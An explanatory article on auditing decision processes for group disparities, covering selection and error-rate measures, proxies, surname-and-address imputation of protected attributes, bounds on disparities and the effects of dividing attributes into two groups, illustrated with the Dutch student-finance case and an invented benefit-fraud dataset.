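# Auditing decision systems for group disparities: two-group comparisons, surrogate models and the decomposition of disparities

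## What an audit of group disparities examines

An audit of group disparities is a systematic check of whether a decision process treats groups of people unequally, by how much, and which parts of the process produce the difference. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age, race or origin on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The decisions may concern job applicants, borrowers, taxpayers or people on parole. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of auditor: internal auditors, who belong to the organisation being audited, external auditors, whom it hires, and third parties, such as regulators and journalists. It also distinguishes retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour, from prospective audits, which test a system before its release or on cases that have not yet come up. An auditor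 following up a suspicion of unequal treatment usually works retrospectively, from decisions the organisation has already made.

### The decision process and its records

A decision process is everything between a person's record and the outcome: rules, models, thresholds and human choices. It may include machine learning but need not. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents lived at the address they had given. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how DUO chose whom to check. A simple rule gave each student a score between 0 and 180, based on type of education, age and the distance to the parents' address. Students with 60 points or more counted as high risk. Analysts then followed operational instructions to pick students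 for investigation.

DUO's risk score did not use students' origin, but according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), students with a non-European migration background were placed in the high-risk category twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Investigators then reviewed social media and other details, and selected students with a migration background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students. An auditor who had looked only at the scoring rule would have missed most of the problem. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a compensation plan of 61 million euros.

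The audit examines the whole decision process, and the auditor has to set the boundaries of that process at the outset. Laws that require audits do not always set them. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur point out that its rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the hiring process around it.

A process leaves records of the inputs (what the organisation knew about each person), any score or risk category, the decision at each stage, and the result of whatever followed. The results are the least complete. A fraud department learns whether a claim was in order only if it checks the claim, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. In the two years of Dutch data that Holstege and colleagues studied, the agency had assigned or considered scores for 298,882 students, but the true answer was known only for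 the 3,179 whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand. The protected attribute is often missing too. The Dutch auditors had no data on individual students' origins, so they used group totals from the national statistics office.

### Three levels of access

The information an organisation provides limits what an auditor can find out. At the lowest level of access, the auditor gets only records. These may be just counts per group, which can be enough to measure a disparity. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in 2021 compared how a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance had classified men and women. The institute had only tables of correct and incorrect classifications, but its comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

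However, counts are a poor guide to the causes of a disparity, because the auditor needs one row per person to compare people with similar files. The news organisation ProPublica used such records, obtained through a public-records request, in its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The number of records also matters. In simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues found that small extracts could make the wrong group look disadvantaged.

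Black-box access also lets the auditor write their own records, submit them to the system as test cases and observe the outputs. The auditor can then change one entry, such as the postcode, while keeping everything else the same. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this level of access, mainly because a company's training data or design documents are compatible with many different finished models, whereas the output of the finished model is evidence about that model. Testing also does not require the company to disclose trade secrets, and an auditor can do it before anyone has been harmed.

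Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In an audit for disparities, a test case also shows only how the system responds to one record, not how common such records are in each group, so the auditor still needs data on the real population. The method suits software much better than people, because a fraud investigator will not work through ten thousand made-up files.

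*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) divides full inspection into white-box access, to a model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access, to material such as code, documentation, data and the findings of internal evaluations. With these an auditor can trace a disparity to a line of code or an instruction to staff. But inspection does not replace records of decisions. The agency that ran the Dutch scoring rule could see all three of its factors, yet the unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years.

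### An invented example and the basic measures

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 10,000 claimants and selects 940 of them for a fraud check. An auditor suspects that selection depends on where claimants were born. These data are invented and are used again in later sections.

| Place of birth | Claimants | Selected | Selection rate | Not selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
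| Native-born | 7,000 | 658 | 9.4% | 90.6% | 0.93 |
| Neighbouring country | 2,000 | 62 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 1.00 |
| Elsewhere | 1,000 | 220 | 22.0% | 78.0% | 0.80 |

Write G for a claimant's group, and let D equal 1 if the agency selects the claimant and 0 if it does not. The selection rate of group g is the share of the group that the agency selects:

s(g) = P(D = 1 | G = g)

The bar means "given that", so the formula is the probability that someone is selected given that they belong to group g. A disparity is the difference between two such rates, s(a) − s(b), which Zaccour and colleagues call the *statistical parity difference*. The selection rate is 12.6 percentage points higher for claimants born elsewhere than for native-born claimants.

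Ratios are the other common way to compare rates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In a worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) advance, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool produces scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

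In hiring, selection is what people want. In a fraud check it is what they want to avoid, so the formula has to use the favourable outcome, which is being left alone:

impact ratio(g) = (1 − s(g)) / (the highest value of 1 − s among the groups)

For claimants born elsewhere, the impact ratio is 78.0 / 96.9, or 0.80. How large the disparity looks depends on which outcome is compared. Claimants born elsewhere are about a fifth less likely to be left alone than those from the neighbouring country, but about seven times as likely to face a check (22.0 / 3.1). When an agency selects few people, the favourable rates are all close to 100%, so the impact ratio stays close to 1 however uneven the selection is. An auditor who reports a ratio should therefore state which outcome it refers to, and preferably give the underlying rates. Whether 0.80 is low enough to matter, and whether chance could have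 produced it, are separate questions.

Selection rates take no account of whether a check was warranted. Error rates do. Let Y equal 1 if a claim really contains fraud and 0 if it does not. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the agency selects, and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent ones whom it passes over:

FPR(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

FNR(g) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = g)

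An error-rate disparity is a difference between groups in the false positive rate or the false negative rate. It can exist even when selection rates are equal. For example, an agency might check 10% of the claims from each of two groups but pick mostly fraudulent claims in one group and mostly honest ones in the other.

Selective labels prevent the auditor from computing the false positive rate here. The auditor would need to know how many of all 1,000 claimants born elsewhere were honest, but the agency will learn the truth only about the 220 it selected. The auditor can use the records to calculate the share of checks that uncover fraud, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g), but this can't replace the false positive rate because it describes only the people the agency chose to check. Holstege and colleagues also had too few true outcomes, so they based their audit on the rate of high-risk classification.

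### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, and measuring it does not establish its cause or whether it is discrimination, which is a legal conclusion. At the University of California, Berkeley, graduate programmes admitted women less often than men, but women had applied to departments with lower admission rates. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) cites this as a real disparity in a process judged legal overall. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), discrimination is direct when someone is treated worse than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. It is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate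 and necessary means. The nearest American terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, match these only loosely, because the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment by intent, which the European definition of direct discrimination does not mention. The American position is also in dispute, since the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied.

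Grabowicz and colleagues express the distinction in probabilities, and their version is useful because it tells an auditor what to compare. Let X stand for the relevant contents of a person's record. A process free of direct discrimination gives people with the same record the same chance of selection, whatever their group:

P(D = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D = 1 | X = x, G = b)

Equal impact is the condition s(a) = s(b), which does not refer to the record. A process can satisfy the first condition but fail this one whenever the groups' records differ. Much of an auditor's later work is finding out how much of a disparity arises this way.

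### Why leaving the attribute out does not remove a disparity

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) classes *fairness through unawareness*, the practice of leaving protected attributes such as race or origin out of a system's data, as generally insufficient. Organisations accused of unequal treatment often cite this practice in their defence. However, the data may still contain proxies, which are recorded variables that are associated with a protected attribute and can carry its influence. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single variable, such as the name on a CV, can reveal gender, as can a combination of variables, such as a person's browsing history.

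A small loan model from Grabowicz and colleagues makes the mechanism exact. Let x₁ be an applicant's relative salary, x₂ the wealth of the applicant's postcode, and z the applicant's race, with a positive value for White applicants and a negative one for everyone else. Biased clerks set the interest rate at

y = b − x₁ − z

where b is a fixed base rate. At equal salaries, White applicants pay less. Suppose that salary is unrelated to race and to postcode, while postcode and race have a positive correlation r. A linear model trained on the clerks' decisions with all three variables will recover their formula, race included. If the developers delete z and train again, they get

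ŷ = b − x₁ − r·x₂

The clerks had never used the postcode, but the model uses it because, once z is removed, the postcode is the best remaining predictor of z. With both variables in standard units, the best linear guess at z is r·x₂, where r is their correlation. The groups' average postcode values differ by r times the gap in z, and the model multiplies that difference by r again, so r² of the original gap in interest rates remains. With a correlation of 0.5 that is a quarter of the gap, and with 0.9 it is 81%. Several weak proxies together can have the same effect as a strong one.

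In the loan model, the bias comes from the clerks and enters the model through the proxy. The Dutch rule was not trained on data, and its disparity arose because its criteria were unevenly distributed across groups. Holstege and colleagues used a clustering program to split 214,599 students into three clusters by the rule's variables, isolating students with unusually high or low rates of high-risk classification. In the cluster with the highest rate, 50% of students counted as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. These students were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The cluster with the lowest rate consisted entirely of university students, of whom 3% counted as high risk and an estimated 10% had a non-European background. In the remaining cluster, 19% counted as high risk and an estimated 17% had a non-European background.

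Deleting every proxy is not an easy way out, since a variable can be associated with origin and also be relevant to the decision. Distance from the parents' home is at least a plausible clue to whether a student has really moved out. Deleting the protected attribute from the records, meanwhile, leaves the disparity where it was and makes it harder to measure. The auditor's first task is thus to get hold of the very information that the system leaves out. The work then runs in this order:

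1. Obtain the protected attribute, or estimate it.
2. Divide it into two groups to compare.
3. Measure the disparity and its uncertainty.
4. If the logic of the decisions is hidden, fit a surrogate: a model that imitates them and that the auditor can study.
5. Work out how much of the disparity goes with differences in the groups' records, and decide which of those variables to hold fixed.
6. Locate the stage of the process that produces the disparity.
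7. Report the finding and what it can prove in law.

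## Finding out who belongs to which group

Organisations often lack the protected attribute because the law keeps them from asking for it. American lenders may not discriminate by race, and outside mortgage lending they generally may not ask applicants about it, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. France and many other European countries collect no racial statistics, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026). Other organisations could ask but prefer not to hold sensitive data. An auditor can still ask people directly, link the records to a source that has the attribute, work from group totals, or estimate each person's group from their name and address.

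### Asking, linking and using totals

Self-report is usually the best evidence, since an outsider's guess about someone's origin can be wrong. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) reports that experts strongly recommend it, but that few people answer voluntary questions and some communities decline more often than others. A low response rate in one group makes that group's selection rate less precise but doesn't necessarily distort it. The measured rate will be too low, however, if people who were checked answer less often than people who were not. In the invented benefit example, the agency selected 220 of the 1,000 claimants born elsewhere for checks. If half of the unchecked claimants in that group answer a survey but only a quarter of the checked ones do, the auditor will find 55 checks among 445 respondents, a rate of 12.4% instead of the true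 22%.

An auditor can avoid a new survey by linking the decision records to another dataset that includes group membership. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) matched American tax records by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, on which many voters have stated their race. They found a unique match for 47%, or about 2.5 million records. Treasury staff did the matching in a closed environment, apart from the main analysis. Registered voters in one state are not a random sample of taxpayers, and only a few American states publish voters' race. But a partial match is still valuable, because the auditor can use it to test estimates made for everyone else.

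Totals from a statistics office protect privacy best, but their usefulness depends on how the office breaks them down. Suppose the auditor learns only that 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants were born elsewhere and that the agency selected 940 people. Any number of those 940 could have been born elsewhere, so the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. If the office instead counts the group separately among selected and unselected claimants, the auditor can calculate the rate exactly without learning any individual's origin. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) covers intermediate cases, where an auditor has several incomplete datasets and computes the range of disparities compatible with all of them.

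Bogen warns against using neighbourhood totals to assign every resident to the local majority group, because minority members who live among the majority then disappear from the analysis.

### Imputation from surname and address

Imputation replaces the missing attribute with a probability. The usual method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates this probability from a person's surname and address. The surname figures come from the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) announced new tables by race and Hispanic origin, including first names for the first time since 1990. A country that does not record origin has no such official table.

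To keep the benefit example to two groups, count native-born claimants and those from the neighbouring country together. Let B equal 1 for a claimant born elsewhere and 0 for anyone else. For a person with surname n in area a, Bayes' rule gives

P(B = 1 | n, a) = P(B = 1 | n) · P(a | B = 1) / [P(B = 1 | n) · P(a | B = 1) + P(B = 0 | n) · P(a | B = 0)]

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname were born elsewhere. The claimant's district is home to 4% of all people born elsewhere and to 1% of everyone else. The calculation is then

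0.30 × 0.04 / (0.30 × 0.04 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.012 / 0.019 = 0.63

The surname alone suggested a probability of 30%, and the address raises it to 63%.

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues set out the two assumptions behind the formula in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023). The first is that the tables describe the people in the audit. Benefit claimants are not a cross-section of the country, and if people born elsewhere are more common among them than in the general population, the estimated probabilities of being born elsewhere will be too low. McCartan and colleagues advise using the group's share of the audited population where it is known. The second assumption is that, within a group, surname and area are unrelated. It fails when relatives live near each other, or when a broad category covers communities that have different surnames and live in different areas.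 Among Asian Americans, for instance, people named Gupta are more likely than others to live in the eastern United States.

Even so, researchers have generally found the probabilities well calibrated, meaning that of the people with an estimated probability of 63%, about 63% belong to the group. Elzayn and colleagues compared the estimates with self-reported race among their linked voters. The two matched fairly well, but the estimates seemed somewhat too low for Black taxpayers claiming a tax credit for low earners. They corrected for this in a robustness check and got much the same results.

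### Cutting the probability at 0.5

An auditor who wants two groups can label everyone whose estimated probability of membership is above 0.5 as a member and everyone else as a non-member. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of the error this can cause. A lender approves all 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood and none of the 100 from a poor one. The applicants from the rich neighbourhood are 70 members of group *a* and 30 of group *b*, and those from the poor one are 30 members of *a* and 70 of *b*. The true approval rates are 70% for *a* and 30% for *b*, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the applicants' neighbourhoods would label everyone from the rich one as *a* and everyone from the poor one as *b*, and would measure a gap of 100 points.

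The alternative is to use the probabilities as weights. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a member of *a* and 0.3 of a member of *b*. Writing b for the estimated probability that B = 1, and D for the decision as before, the weighted selection rates are

members: Σ b·D / Σ b

non-members: Σ (1 − b)·D / Σ (1 − b)

In the lending example, weighting gives the exact answer, 40 points, because the lender treats the two groups alike within each neighbourhood. If a process treats people in the same neighbourhood differently by group, weighting also gives a wrong answer.

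For example, suppose imputation sorts the claimants in the benefit data into three probability levels. The auditor sees the first three columns of the table but not the last two.

| Estimated probability of birth elsewhere | Claimants | Selected | Born elsewhere: selected / total | Others: selected / total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 604 | 16 / 160 (10%) | 588 / 7,840 (7.5%) |
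| 0.20 | 1,200 | 144 | 48 / 240 (20%) | 96 / 960 (10%) |
| 0.75 | 800 | 192 | 156 / 600 (26%) | 36 / 200 (18%) |
| All | 10,000 | 940 | 220 / 1,000 (22%) | 720 / 9,000 (8%) |

The true disparity is 14.0 points. Weighting gives rates of 18.5% and 8.4%, a disparity of 10.1 points. The cut gives 24.0% and 8.1%, a disparity of 15.9 points, which is closer only by luck. The cut misses 400 of the 1,000 people born elsewhere, which raises the estimate because the agency selected them less often than the 600 the cut includes. It also includes 200 people who were not born elsewhere, which lowers the estimate. With other data, both errors could push the estimate in the same direction, and with a cut at 0.8 the group would be empty.

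Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications with self-reported race. They imputed race using only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Cutting overstated the disparities between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, more so at higher cuts, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%.

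Labels also distort group sizes. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied a commercial voter file that gives each person the most likely label. In North Carolina, it contained 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the number who identified themselves that way. Poor calibration accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall and the labelling for the other 11.9. An 80% threshold made the undercount worse. Their first recommendation is to use probabilities instead of labels wherever possible.

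Converting group probabilities into labels can shrink a disparity as well as exaggerate it. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, compared turnout among 464,700 voters in one North Carolina county, imputing race from surname alone and controlling for voting precinct. By self-reported race, Hispanic voters' turnout was 0.551 standard deviations below that of White voters. The estimated gap was 0.454 with imputed labels and 0.520 with a regression on the probabilities. For Asian voters, the corresponding figures were 0.525, 0.428 and 0.524. The gap for Black voters was small, at 0.076 by self-report, and the probabilities underestimated it more (0.011) than the labels did (0.040). Xin and colleagues also found that imputed labels can shrink or inflate a disparity, in their study of car insurance premiums.

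A large sample doesn't solve the problem. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the confidence interval around the label-based estimate was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

### Bounding the true disparity

Elzayn and colleagues use two estimates that are computed from the same probabilities but can err in opposite directions. The first is the weighted estimate, and the second is the slope of a straight line fitted to the decisions against b. This slope is the predicted difference in selection between someone with b = 1 and someone with b = 0. Under conditions that an auditor can partly check, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

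The derivation uses covariance, written Cov, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Var is the variance. Let Δ be the true disparity, P(D = 1 | B = 1) − P(D = 1 | B = 0). Because B takes only the values 0 and 1,

Δ = Cov(D, B) / Var(B)

The auditor does not observe B and so can't compute Cov(D, B), but can compute Cov(D, b). In a large sample with calibrated probabilities, the weighted estimate Δ_w and the slope Δ_l are

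Δ_w = Cov(D, b) / Var(B)

Δ_l = Cov(D, b) / Var(b)

The law of total covariance splits any covariance into the average covariance within subgroups and the covariance between the subgroups' averages. Take people with the same b as a subgroup. Calibration means that the average of B among them is b, so

Cov(D, B) = E[Cov(D, B | b)] + Cov(D, b)

where E denotes an average over the population. Dividing by Var(B) and rearranging gives the bias of the weighted estimate:

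Δ_w = Δ − E[Cov(D, B | b)] / Var(B)

Now take members and non-members as the subgroups. Their average decisions differ by Δ and their average probabilities by Var(b) / Var(B), so the covariance between the averages is Δ · Var(b). Hence

Cov(D, b) = E[Cov(D, b | B)] + Δ · Var(b)

and dividing by Var(b) gives the bias of the slope:

Δ_l = Δ + E[Cov(D, b | B)] / Var(b)

If both average covariances are positive, then Δ_w ≤ Δ ≤ Δ_l. If both are negative, the order is reversed. If their signs differ, both estimates fall on the same side of Δ, so they do not bound it.

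E[Cov(D, B | b)] is positive if the agency tends to select members more often than non-members with the same estimated probability. The table shows this at every level, for example 26% against 18% in the third row. E[Cov(D, b | B)] is positive if, within each group, the agency tends to select people with higher estimated probabilities more often. This also holds, since the rates rise down the last two columns. Cov(D, b) is 0.00909, Var(B) is 0.09 and Var(b) is 0.0401, so the weighted estimate is 10.1 points and the slope is 22.7. The true disparity of 14.0 points lies between them.

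The interval is wide because the imputed probabilities predict group membership poorly. The ratio of the lower estimate to the upper is Var(b) / Var(B), which is 0.45 here and would be 1 if the probabilities identified everyone's group correctly.

To check the signs, an auditor needs some people whose group is known. Among their linked voters, Elzayn and colleagues found that both covariances were positive, for taxpayers overall and for claimants of the low-earners' credit. For taxpayers who did not claim the credit, they could not establish whether the covariance that must be positive for the slope to be an upper bound was positive. Their bounds on the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Without the sign conditions, bounds from the separate datasets could not show which group was audited at a higher rate.

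McCartan and colleagues estimate a single number by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area with the same other recorded characteristics. They can then use differences in outcome between surnames to estimate differences between races. They tested this on party registration in North Carolina, where the share of registered Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and their method gave 48.5. But the assumption fails if officials react to the name itself, so an auditor who suspects investigators of picking out foreign-sounding names should prefer the bounds if the sign conditions hold.

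### Estimating group shares without labelling individuals

A selection rate is a property of a group, so an auditor can estimate it without deciding who belongs to the group. Quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates what share of a set of people belongs to a class. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, apply it to group disparities. The auditor estimates the group's share separately among selected and unselected people, and then turns the shares into a selection rate:

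P(D = 1 | B = 1) = P(B = 1 | D = 1) · P(D = 1) / P(B = 1)

A common technique, adjusted counting, starts from imperfect labels and corrects their total. Let q be the share of people labelled as members, t the share of true members who get that label, and f the share of non-members who get it by mistake. The true share is then

(q − f) / (t − f)

In the benefit example, the cut at 0.5 labels 192 of the 940 selected claimants, or 20.4%, as born elsewhere. Among selected claimants, t is 70.9% and f is 5.0%, so the corrected share is 15.4 / 65.9, or 23.4%, which matches the true figure of 220 of 940. The same correction among unselected claimants, using their own error rates, gives 8.6%. Together, the two shares give the correct selection rate of 22%.

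The auditor has to estimate the error rates from a smaller sample in which each person's group is known, and do so separately for selected and unselected people because the rates differ between them. If software makes the decisions, the auditor can run it on outside records to see whom it would select, but if staff make them, the sample has to consist of people the staff dealt with.

Fabris and colleagues show that cutting and weighting are simple quantification methods, and that others estimated disparities more accurately in their experiments. Quantification also works better when the make-up of the population changes after the auditor has collected the sample. Two of the methods estimated the disparity precisely but classified individuals poorly, which reduces the risk that someone will later use the audit's tools to infer people's origin.

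A related correction helps outside auditors who receive only totals. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025), the auditor targets two advertisements at the same audience, and the platform reports how many people saw each but not who they were. In simulations, errors in inferring people's groups hid real differences in delivery when the sample or the difference was small. Correcting for the expected error made these differences detectable.

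### What an audit with incomplete labels should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that compare several ways of reducing disparities and recommend one. The experiment used American census survey data to compare five methods, including a model with no correction, on four prediction tasks, such as income. Tomar hid varying proportions of the race and sex labels from the methods, sometimes at random and sometimes mostly for people outside the largest group, and recorded how often the recommendation changed.

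The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons with some labels missing, but this is not clear evidence of damage from missing data, because it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the 53.8% includes ordinary sampling variation. With no labels at all, the figure was 60.2%, but two of the methods then became identical to the ordinary model, so some of the changes were only in name. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

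Tomar kept the full labels to evaluate the methods, so the experiment left out the uncertainty about who belongs to which group. The results therefore do not show that missing labels are harmless when an auditor measures a disparity.

Tomar proposes nine disclosures. Three describe the comparison: the candidate methods, the rule for choosing among them, and which of them give identical predictions. Three more help readers interpret the rates: how much the result changes in a rerun with full labels, how many people have a known group, and whether labels are missing more often in some groups. The last three concern which groups fare worst: disparities for combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often a different group becomes the worst served between runs.

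For an audit of past decisions, what matters most is how many people have a known group and which people's labels are missing. New York City's rules for hiring tools require auditors to state how many people's category is unknown. An auditor who imputes groups should also report where the name and area tables came from, how well the probabilities matched known cases, and both the weighted estimate and the slope.

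## Dividing a protected attribute into two groups

Birthplace can take dozens of values, and age can take almost any value from 18 to 90. Before measuring a disparity, auditors usually reduce such an attribute to two groups, a step called dichotomising. The result of the audit can depend on how they divide it. In the invented benefit data, one natural division shows no disparity and another shows a disparity of 14 percentage points.

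### Why auditors work with two groups

One reason for dividing a protected attribute into two groups is legal, since someone who complains of discrimination usually has to show worse treatment than some comparison group. A statute sometimes sets the boundary between the groups. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of the American Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects workers aged 40 and over.

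The usual measures also compare only two groups at a time. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied how auditors of the same system can share their test queries. They gave every attribute just two values because they saw no clear consensus on how to define fairness for attributes with more.

Two large groups also give steadier rates than many small ones. One dataset used by de Vos and colleagues describes 1,000 German loan applicants by five attributes, including age, gender and marital status. With two values each, the attributes define 32 combinations, with about 31 applicants per combination. The finer categories that the same paper lists as an alternative would give 240 combinations, with about four applicants in each. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a study of coronary care,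 similarly argues that when few patients have the outcome of interest, a two-way threshold fixed in advance loses detail but keeps the model stable. An auditor has much the same problem with small numbers when an agency checks only a few dozen people a year.

Researchers often dichotomise without any such need. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers. The COMPAS data divide defendants into six racial categories, and Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers had handled them. Thirty-eight papers had discarded the smaller groups and 20 had merged groups, which left only two groups in 53 papers. Just one paper kept the full data, and no other paper kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

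These choices can change the conclusions. Nine papers in the survey used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. They prepared the data in seven ways, which included three methods of dividing age into two groups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. The versions also differed in which attribute counted as protected and which release of the data the researchers used, so the way age was divided is only part of the explanation.

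### Choosing the groups

An auditor can divide a protected attribute into two groups by using a boundary from the law, comparing one group with everyone else, comparing the most favoured group with everyone else, or searching the data for a split. The benefit data has three birthplace categories, which can be divided into two groups in three ways.

| Split | First group selected | Second group selected | Disparity (points) |
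| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native-born / foreign-born | 658 of 7,000 (9.4%) | 282 of 3,000 (9.4%) | 0.0 |
| Neighbouring country / everyone else | 62 of 2,000 (3.1%) | 878 of 8,000 (11.0%) | 7.9 |
| Elsewhere / everyone else | 220 of 1,000 (22.0%) | 720 of 9,000 (8.0%) | 14.0 |

Native-born against foreign-born is the split that many auditors would try first, and it shows nothing. The foreign-born rate is an average of two very different rates, weighted by group size:

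(2,000 × 3.1% + 1,000 × 22.0%) / 3,000 = 9.4%

The agency's light treatment of people from the neighbouring country cancels out its heavy treatment of people born elsewhere. The example was contrived to make the cancellation exact, but partial cancellation can happen whenever an auditor merges groups with above-average rates and groups with below-average rates.

Comparing the most favoured group with everyone else reveals a disparity but shows little about who is disadvantaged. Seven-eighths of "everyone else" are native-born, so the 7.9 points mostly reflect the difference between native-born claimants and those from the neighbouring country. Claimants born elsewhere are 18.9 points above the most favoured group. New York City's impact ratio avoids diluting such gaps by treating each category separately.

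If the suspicion concerns people born elsewhere, the relevant split is between them and everyone else. The auditor must still decide whom to include in the comparison. Leaving out the neighbouring-country group, as most of the COMPAS papers did with their smaller groups, would reduce the disparity from 14.0 to 12.6 points.

An attribute with K categories can be split into two groups in 2^(K−1) − 1 ways, which is 3 for three categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. An auditor who does not choose a split in advance therefore has a lot of freedom to find a disparity, or to avoid finding one.

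### Cutting a continuous attribute

Suppose that 8,000 of the claimants are aged 20 to 59, with 2,000 in each decade. The agency selected 12% of those in their twenties, 6% of those in their thirties, 6% of those in their forties and 12% of those in their fifties. An auditor who divides them at 40, the American legal boundary, will find that 360 of the 4,000 people in each group were selected, or 9%, and so no disparity. A cut at 30 gives 12% for the younger group and 8% for the older, a disparity of 4 points to the disadvantage of the young. A cut at 50 also gives a disparity of 4 points, but to the disadvantage of the old. All three calculations are correct, but none shows that the agency selected people in their twenties and fifties at twice the rate of those in their thirties and forties.

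An analyst cannot detect a non-linear relationship with only two groups (*State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, 2020). For this reason, many statisticians prefer three or more groups (Altman, *Categorising continuous variables*, 1991). If claimants are spread evenly within each decade, three age groups of equal size would have selection rates of 10.5%, 6.0% and 10.5%, which would show the dip in the middle.

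A legal age boundary is relevant only where the law applies. The 1967 act concerns employment, so it would not govern checks on benefits. Wang mentions another American statute, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which applies to federal financial assistance and covers other age groups. Much of the research on fairness has no legal reason for its age boundaries. Wang cites an evaluation of language models that compared people over 60 with those under 60. De Vos and colleagues divide age at 25, but they put people who are exactly 25 in the older group in one dataset and in the younger group in another.

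Cutting is costly even when the relationship is a straight line, because it treats a 41-year-old like an 80-year-old and unlike a 39-year-old. If the attribute follows a normal distribution, dichotomising multiplies its correlation with the outcome by

h / √(π(1 − π))

where π is the share of people on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median this is 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.80. The sample needed to detect a correlation grows roughly with the inverse of its square, so a median split wastes about 1 − 0.80², or 36%, of the data. *Checking assumptions* (2026), on the analysis of sex and gender in health research, gives the same figure for a correlation of 0.4. The loss increases away from the middle, as *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (2023) also reports. By the formula, a cut that leaves a tenth of people on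 one side wastes about 66%.

An auditor with hundreds of thousands of records can do without a third of them, but an auditor with 300 who loses a third may miss a real disparity. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012) states that a cut at the median or another percentile fixed in advance does not introduce bias. Choosing the cut by looking at the outcomes does.

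### Searching for the largest disparity

An auditor who doesn't know which age to use as the cutoff may try every possible age and keep the one that gives the largest or most significant disparity. Medical researchers have chosen cutoffs for laboratory measurements this way for decades, and statisticians have studied the consequences in detail.

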